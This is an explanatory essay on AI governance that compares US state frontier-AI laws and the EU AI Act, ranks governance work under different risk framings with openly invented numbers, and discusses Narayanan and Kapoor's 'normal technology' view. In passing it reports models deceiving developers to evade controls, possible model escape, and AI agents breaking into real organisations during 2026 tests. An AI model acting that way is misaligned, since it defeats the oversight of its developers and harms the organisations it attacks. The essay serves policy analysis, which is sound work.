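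Other American laws cover discrimination by AI. Since January 2026 the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in hiring in a way that has a discriminatory effect, and has required them to tell people when they use it. The act has no threshold of 50 victims, so one rejected applicant can complain. When California's legislature passed SB 1047, the legal blog Inside Global Tech expected the bill to become a de facto national standard alongside Colorado's new law on AI discrimination. States can therefore address both catastrophe and discrimination through separate laws, although the same officials may have to enforce both.

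The EU's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, so it could cover discrimination that came from a very capable general-purpose model and spread to thousands of employers. But discrimination is not one of the code's four named risks, and much hiring software doesn't depend on such a model. The AI Act deals with hiring mainly through separate rules for "high-risk" uses.

The state laws do not cover gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of control, because they require a single incident. Even a model's escape from its developer's control counts only if it could lead to the required deaths, injuries or damage. SB 1047 had no general single-incident rule and also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity, so a lawyer could have argued that it covered gradual disempowerment. But the harm had to be to public safety and security, and a particular model had to have caused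 or materially enabled it.

Europe's reference to society as a whole seems to fit the slow case better, but the code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model. In the slow case, people might be able to shut down any one model but unable to manage if they shut down all of them. A company can't detect that dependence by testing its own model.

The state laws are better at catching early signs of a sudden loss of control. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. They don't have to report deception that happens in a test designed to provoke it. Most other incidents must be reported only if someone is injured or killed, or if a catastrophe has already happened. California's law therefore probably wouldn't have required developers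 to report the 2026 break-ins by AI agents unless a model had also deceived them.

### How California got from SB 1047 to SB 53

Supporters of SB 1047 used the extinction framing to argue for the bill, but legislators left it out of the legal definitions. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quoted the 2023 extinction statement in full and called the bill a strong framework for dealing with a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". One of the bill's sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is linked to the organisation that published the statement. The bill's own findings describe weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks as threats to public safety and security.

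The state Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, but much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed it, as Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

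These objections don't explain why Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year later. That law has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds a revenue test, so it focuses even more on the biggest companies. It also applies regardless of whether a system makes critical decisions. By then he had received a report from experts he had convened, which may have satisfied his wish for evidence. The clearest difference between the bills, though, is that SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whereas SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish their own safety plans and follow them.

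Legislators weakened SB 53 further in response to opposition. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. But they broadened the law by lowering the casualty threshold. An earlier version, described in another analysis by the committee, required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, while the final law requires more than 50. Companies had more reason to oppose the audits and fines than the lower casualty threshold.

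New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amended version she signed in March 2026 closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

Illinois restored the audits and is the only one of the three states to require them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose information but leaves the public to judge it. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

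### Why legislators chose numbers

A threshold of 50 casualties covers extinction, but it treats 51 deaths and eight billion deaths as the same kind of event, which Bostrom argues we should not do.

The difference matters when a developer decides which risks are "material". Suppose it estimates a one in 1,000 chance that its model will help someone kill 60 people, and a one in a million chance that the model will cause human extinction. The expected deaths are 0.06 in the first case and 8,000 in the second. The developer might still plan for the attack and dismiss extinction as too unlikely to be material. The state laws don't settle whether that is correct, and a court could disagree, because American judges weigh an event's size as well as its probability when they decide what is material in securities cases.

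Legislators had several likely reasons to accept this drawback, although some have to be inferred from the laws' wording. One is that a court can count casualties after an attack, whereas no court would exist after human extinction. To punish a company beforehand for risking extinction, a prosecutor would have to prove a probability on which leading researchers disagree completely. Numbers also make it easier for companies to know what they must do. Similarly, under SB 53, officials who review the definitions of who is covered must consider whether developers can work out before training if the law applies to them, and whether outsiders can check this.

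Causation is also hard to prove. A terrorist who uses a model makes his own choices, so lawyers for the terrorist, the developer and the victims may each blame someone different. The original RAISE Act required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts California's "materially contribute" standard and lets a developer argue that another person or factor was responsible. Causation is open to dispute even for a single attack, so lawyers could hardly prove that a model released in 2027 led to a dictatorship in 2300.

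The American constitution also limits the states. Federal law overrides state law, and SB 53 does not apply where the two conflict. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Courts can also strike down a law too vague for people to know what it forbids, and a penalty based on a "drastic loss of humanity's potential" would be at serious risk of this. All three states exclude lawful activity by the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk. This is a large gap for someone worried about AI-enabled coups, because a president might be able to take the early steps lawfully.

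A finite threshold also helped to hold a coalition together, because supporters didn't need a view about the far future. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists the Service Employees International Union among SB 53's supporters, alongside groups worried about AI going rogue. Anthropic also supported the bill. The bill proposed a public computing centre to widen access to AI, with labour representatives on the body that would plan it. People with different priorities could therefore support the same law, as they had signed the same statement in 2023.

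### Europe's delay as a test of distraction

Europe is a harder test of the distraction hypothesis than the American states, because one institution was responsible for both kinds of rule. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission would gain powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and when most rules for high-risk uses, including hiring, would begin. The Commission gained its powers on that date, but the high-risk rules did not begin.

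*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were due to apply. It postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Employers who use AI to choose staff therefore have another 16 months before the new duties apply, although European equality and data protection law still covers them.

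Critics of the extinction framing could find it highly suggestive that the rules closest to existential risk went ahead on time while the rules on discrimination did not. They could also point out that Yoshua Bengio, who signed the extinction statement, chaired one of the groups that drafted the code of practice.

When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it gave different reasons. The technical standards companies needed were late, and many governments had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. Starting on time would have raised companies' costs by making them comply without knowing exactly how. The Commission also wanted simpler rules to make European business more competitive.

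In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, also called for a two-year pause in the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. They got a delay only for high-risk uses. People who fear extinction had no obvious reason to want either delay, and the official case for delay doesn't rely on their arguments.

The rules on general-purpose models were also easier to put into effect, for reasons that don't depend on concern about extinction. They apply to a small number of developers, and a central office in Brussels enforces them using a code that independent experts wrote in under a year. The high-risk rules apply to thousands of employers, banks, schools and public bodies, and need working authorities in 27 countries.

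Existential-risk advocacy could still have contributed indirectly to the delay of the high-risk rules. Officials who spent months on the code had less time for guidance for employers, and politicians may have found it easier to postpone the rules because they could point to progress on the most powerful models. But European standards bodies were responsible for the late standards, while other experts drafted the code, so the two projects competed for staff less than it might seem. The amending law also bans AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, so legislators were willing to act on present harms when the remedy was simple and popular. On this evidence, business pressure and poor preparation explain the delay much better than distraction by existential risk does.

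## How each framing ranks governance work

The European Commission had practical reasons for delaying its hiring rules. But even an authority with finished standards and enough staff must decide what to do first, and its choice depends partly on how it frames AI risk. Six kinds of work cover much of what governments, charities and research institutes could fund:

- audits and incident reporting, in which outsiders examine AI systems and developers tell the authorities about failures
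- limits on the largest training runs, such as a licence for any run above a set amount of computing power
- an international agreement on the pace of development
- enforcement against discrimination and fraud
- safeguards against concentrated power, such as checks on who can change a military model's instructions
- policy on digital minds, including whether conscious AI systems should have legal protection.

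In the table, 1 marks the work that someone with a given view would fund first. The ranks are judgements about where each view's arguments lead, and readers could reasonably swap neighbouring ones.

| Work | Extinction first | Long-run quality | People now alive | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and incident reporting | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Limits on training runs | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| International agreement on pace | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
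| Enforcement against discrimination and fraud | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Safeguards against concentrated power | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Policy on digital minds | 5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Someone who prioritizes preventing extinction would rank limits on training first, because they directly restrict the systems that could escape human control. Audits come second because an auditor may discover a danger without having the power to stop it. An agreement between rival powers would protect people better than one country's limits, but the failure of the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy suggests governments would struggle to reach one.

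For someone concerned with long-run quality, safeguards against concentrated power come first, because a single ruler could permanently close off better futures. Policy on digital minds comes second because, although it could affect more beings than anything else on the list, nobody yet knows which laws would help. National limits on training rank below an international agreement because they could leave a few licensed companies in control of the strongest systems.

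A government that applies cost-benefit tests counting only people now alive would start with audits, which are fairly cheap and don't delay new medicines. Limits on training would come second only if the risk of catastrophe were high enough to outweigh the harm from delay. Campaigners against present harms would start with enforcement and want auditors to examine products already on sale. They might also welcome limits on training because data centres use so much water, but they would probably see policy on digital minds as a distraction from the people AI is hurting.

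Audits are the only work in the top three on all four views.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists often compare problems using three factors. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra work would solve, measured here as the share solved by a 1% increase in spending. Neglectedness is how little other people already spend on it. An extra $1 million makes a large difference to a field with $10 million and hardly any to one with $10 billion. Multiplying the three factors gives the good done by an extra $1 million:

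scale × share solved by 1% more spending × percentage increase that $1 million represents

Every number in the following example is invented, including current spending. The example counts only people now alive, and it measures scale in deaths, or in harm that people would consider equally bad. It makes these assumptions:

- AI has a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people, which is 400 million deaths on average. Audits, limits on training or an international agreement would each halve this risk if they succeeded completely.
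- Limits and an agreement would also delay medical advances, at a cost of 60 million lives. This is roughly the number of people who now die each year.
- Discrimination and fraud involving AI do as much harm each year as 200,000 deaths. Superintelligence is ten years away, and the example counts this harm only until then. Audits could prevent half of it.
- There is a 5% chance of a permanent world dictatorship, which people would consider a tenth as bad as death.
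- Policy on digital minds matters only through its effects on people now alive, such as the risk that AI systems outvote them.

| Work | Scale (millions of deaths) | Solved by 1% more spending | Current spending | Increase from $1 million | Deaths avoided by $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 201 | 0.02% | $500 million | 0.2% | 8,040 |
| Limits on training | 140 | 0.01% | $200 million | 0.5% | 7,000 |
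| Concentrated power | 40 | 0.01% | $80 million | 1.25% | 5,000 |
| International agreement | 140 | 0.005% | $200 million | 0.5% | 3,500 |
| Discrimination and fraud | 2 | 0.2% | $400 million | 0.25% | 1,000 |
| Digital minds | 0.5 | 0.01% | $10 million | 10% | 500 |

For audits, $1 million is 0.2% of current spending. If 1% more spending solves 0.02% of the problem, then 0.2% more solves 0.004%, and 0.004% of 201 million is 8,040. Enforcement against discrimination and fraud is ten times as tractable as audits but comes fifth because its scale is a hundred times smaller. Policy on digital minds is by far the most neglected work, but that doesn't make up for the small stakes for living people assumed in the example.

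The method looks more objective than it is, because people can measure even scale in different ways. Suppose humanity has a 95% chance of survival and a surviving civilisation would achieve 5% of what it could. Forethought calculates that flourishing is then 19 times as large a problem as survival if people compare gains of one percentage point in each, and 361 times as large if they compare removing 1% of the shortfall in each.

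### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table shows how the ranks change when one assumption changes at a time. The column for superintelligence in three years also assumes that an international agreement and a policy on digital minds would each take five years to have any effect, so neither does any good.

| Work | Original | 1% risk of extinction | 20% risk of extinction | Superintelligence in 3 years | Agreement 10 times as tractable | Agreement a tenth as tractable |
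|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Limits on training | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Concentrated power | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| International agreement | 4 | 5 | 3 | Joint last | 1 | 6 |
| Discrimination and fraud | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Digital minds | 6 | 4 | 6 | Joint last | 6 | 5 |

Limits on training are the most sensitive to the probability of catastrophe. At a 1% risk, halving the danger saves 40 million lives on average, but the delay leads to 60 million deaths, so limits do more harm than good and rank last. At a 20% risk, they rank first, and the top four are in the same order as for someone who puts preventing extinction first, even though the calculation still ignores future generations.

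The probability of uncontrollable AI matters much less to someone who thinks only about extinction, because it changes the value of audits, limits and an agreement in the same proportion. It makes no difference to a campaigner who counts only present harms. Bristow and colleagues suggest that the two camps' root disagreements include how likely uncontrollable AI is. The example shows why, since a person who counts everyone alive today could move from one camp's priorities towards the other's by changing that one estimate.

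The time until superintelligence has less effect on which work ranks highest. Audits, limits and safeguards against concentrated power stay at the top because, unlike a long negotiation, they could start working within three years.

The international agreement ranks first if its tractability is ten times higher than the original guess, and last if it is ten times lower. An error of that size is easy to make, since nobody has negotiated an agreement on the pace of AI before. Knowing where it belongs on the list would require predicting how Washington and Beijing will behave.

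Audits rank first or second in every column, but the table assumes throughout that perfect audits would remove half of the extinction risk. If companies ignored most of what auditors found, and perfect audits removed only a twentieth of the risk, $1 million would avoid 840 deaths and audits would fall to fifth. The case for audits therefore depends on whether anyone has to act on the results.

### What governments and charities have paid for

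Real budgets are harder to compare than the invented ones, because published figures cover different things.

| Commitment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Britain promised £100 million in 2023 | The taskforce that became its AI institute, for safety work and national "sovereign" capabilities |
| Congress allowed up to $10 million for 2024 | The American AI safety institute |
| Ten American philanthropies promised over $200 million in November 2023 | Work on AI's current harms, over an unstated period |
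| Britain's institute launched a £15 million fund in July 2025 | Research on keeping AI aligned with human intentions |

The philanthropies' promise is worth $100 million a year if they spend it over two years, or $20 million a year over ten. The British money was partly for making the country more capable in AI, so not all of it counts as safety spending. None of the figures includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, or the salaries of ordinary fraud and discrimination investigators, who may handle some cases that involve AI.

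These commitments therefore can't settle which side receives more money, and they don't cover spending since the incidents of 2026. Bristow and colleagues report a complaint that people worried about extinction have been better at attracting funds, recruiting students and placing allies in influential jobs. Some people worried about extinction deny the imbalance. Forethought's estimate that survival receives 10 to 100 times as much good work as flourishing is also a guess, and it leaves out present harms.

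A funder should also consider future spending. Forethought expects people to spend more on preventing extinction as the danger becomes more obvious. There is no comparable demand for good policy on digital minds, so a charity that wants to work where others won't has a reason to choose that area, if it can find something useful to do there.

### If AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it. They therefore consider inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and concentrated power far more important risks than a machine takeover.

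"AI as Normal Technology" describes catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does enormous harm by acting against its makers' intentions, as a speculative risk. This means that further research might show the true risk to be zero. The paper compares it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. They settled the question by watching the asteroid closely and getting better measurements, so the comparison supports research more than complacency.

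Narayanan and Kapoor, like Müller and Spielkamp, object to the kind of arithmetic in the tables above, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes on which to base a probability. They want policymakers to choose measures that still help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions are wrong. The table of changed assumptions is a crude test of this. Audits pass, but limits on training fail when the risk is assumed to be 1%.

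Their preferred strategy is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage. A criminal who uses AI to write a fraudulent email asks the model for nothing obviously harmful, because a persuasive email could just as well be an advertisement. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely on spam filters, safer browsers and staff training instead of expecting the model to refuse. They sort measures for resilience into four groups:

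1. protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
2. building the capacity to respond, for example through research, transparency and more technical expertise in government
3. direct defences that help whatever AI becomes, including early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
4. spreading AI and control over it more widely, by promoting competition, openly released models and a variety of regulators.

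They hope that people with very different beliefs can support the first three groups. The fourth conflicts with the extinction framing, because a superintelligence would be harder to contain if many organisations could build or run one.

The opposite strategy is nonproliferation, keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would fail as training became cheaper and knowledge spread. Nonproliferation would also leave many products dependent on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They would probably rank safeguards against concentrated power near the top of the six kinds of work and limits on training last.

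Campaigners against present harms would find Narayanan and Kapoor useful but imperfect allies. A review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws on harms from today's AI, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. But Narayanan and Kapoor criticise rules that class a whole field, such as hiring, as "high-risk". Within the same field, AI may make important decisions or just read scanned forms, and they think the rules should distinguish between these uses.

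*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) gives three signs that a measure is extraordinary: it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, it burdens people who wouldn't be directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more signs a measure shows, the stronger its justification must be. A presidential order capping training would show all three, while a law requiring companies to report incidents that have already happened would show none.

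The follow-up also admits that resilience is hard to build. Congress would have to pass laws and find money, and agencies would have to help schools, hospitals and power companies defend themselves. A president can restrict a few companies much more quickly. This is a serious weakness in practice, because resilience offers little protection where the government can't do this work competently.

### The challenge from 2026

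Events have cast doubt on the idea that AI will develop like earlier technologies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

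Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports several reasons for caution. The scores come from tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement. Researchers still use the models mostly as assistants. METR put AI's share of the acceleration at about 80%, but considered this estimate very uncertain.

People draw very different conclusions from the report. The blogger TheZvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors, less than a year away. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the opposing arguments, including that AI research has diminishing returns, so each further advance needs far more money and computing power.

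Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sympathises with the sceptics but notes that they have underestimated AI before. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. He thinks the best sceptical arguments dispute how fast and how far AI will go but don't show that it is heading in a different direction. He finds none of them decisive, so he wants governments to take seriously the possibility that the sceptics are wrong.

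Narayanan had already limited his claim by then. In a July talk, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He still expects society to adapt slowly, as factory owners did with electricity. They took about 40 years to get its full benefit because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* also lists an August essay arguing that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

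This is a good defence of their economic forecast, because faster progress inside Anthropic doesn't show that hospitals or law firms will reorganise any sooner. It is a weaker defence of their views on safety because, as they accept in their follow-up, an attacker doesn't have to wait for hospitals to reorganise. The 2025 essay also argued that AI systems would have to prove reliable at minor tasks before anyone trusted them with important ones. The agents that broke into real organisations in 2026 did so during tests, before anyone had decided to trust them, so slow adoption didn't protect those organisations.

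The policies Narayanan and Kapoor propose may be worth adopting even if their forecast is wrong. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. But it also suggests that they may be right about policy, because defenders would be at risk if they slowed down while their adversaries sped up. Stronger defences for hospitals and power grids would help against both criminals and an AI system acting on its own.

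### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Several scholars have tried to find work that both sides can support. Price quotes a 2019 warning by Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh that technology "can exhibit strong path dependence", meaning that decisions made now may limit later choices. For example, a government that set up an incident register for biased welfare software would already have one if an AI agent escaped from a laboratory. Price also argues that scarce money is a reason to study near and distant risks together, because separate specialists may duplicate work or miss connections. He notes that Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher made similar points in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023).

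*Bridging the Gap* (2021), by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons without settling their deeper dispute. The trade unionists and the people worried about rogue AI who supported California's SB 53 did something similar. LawAI, an organisation that works on AI law, makes a related case for "optionality". It favours governance that would be useful in a broad range of scenarios, because nobody knows what very powerful AI will be able to do.

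People who frame AI risk differently are most likely to agree on incident reporting. Someone who fears extinction wants to know when a model deceives its testers, while someone concerned about fraud wants to know how criminals use it. One office could collect both kinds of report. Narayanan and Kapoor include incident reporting among the measures that help however AI develops, and they write in a follow-up that people on both sides of the debate support transparency and audits.

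People would still have to argue about the details of incident reporting and audits. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the EU's reporting duty has important limits, and that regulators must interpret it with its purpose in mind if they want to hear about cases like the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test. Audits also raise a problem of secrecy. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing it could give competitors a roadmap for going faster. His reason is plausible, but withholding the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. A government auditor with a legal right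 to see the evidence could at least check the company's reasons for keeping it secret.

Agreement looks impossible on strict limits for the largest training runs. Under such limits, only a few organisations could build the strongest models. Someone who puts extinction first would see this as an advantage, because inspectors could watch them all. Narayanan and Kapoor see it as the main danger, because those organisations would gain power over everyone else and a single failure could do more damage. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) devotes a section to why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence. A moderate cap might satisfy nobody, because it could burden legitimate developers and still allow a dangerous system.

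The two sides are closer on what happens after training. Narayanan and Kapoor regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention, and accept that it could give defenders time to prepare. For three months before selling a new model to the public, a company might let hospitals and software makers use it to find and repair their own weaknesses. Someone worried about extinction could support this because it would also allow time to check the model for signs of deception. A cap on training doesn't offer this compromise, because it would keep the stronger model from defenders too.
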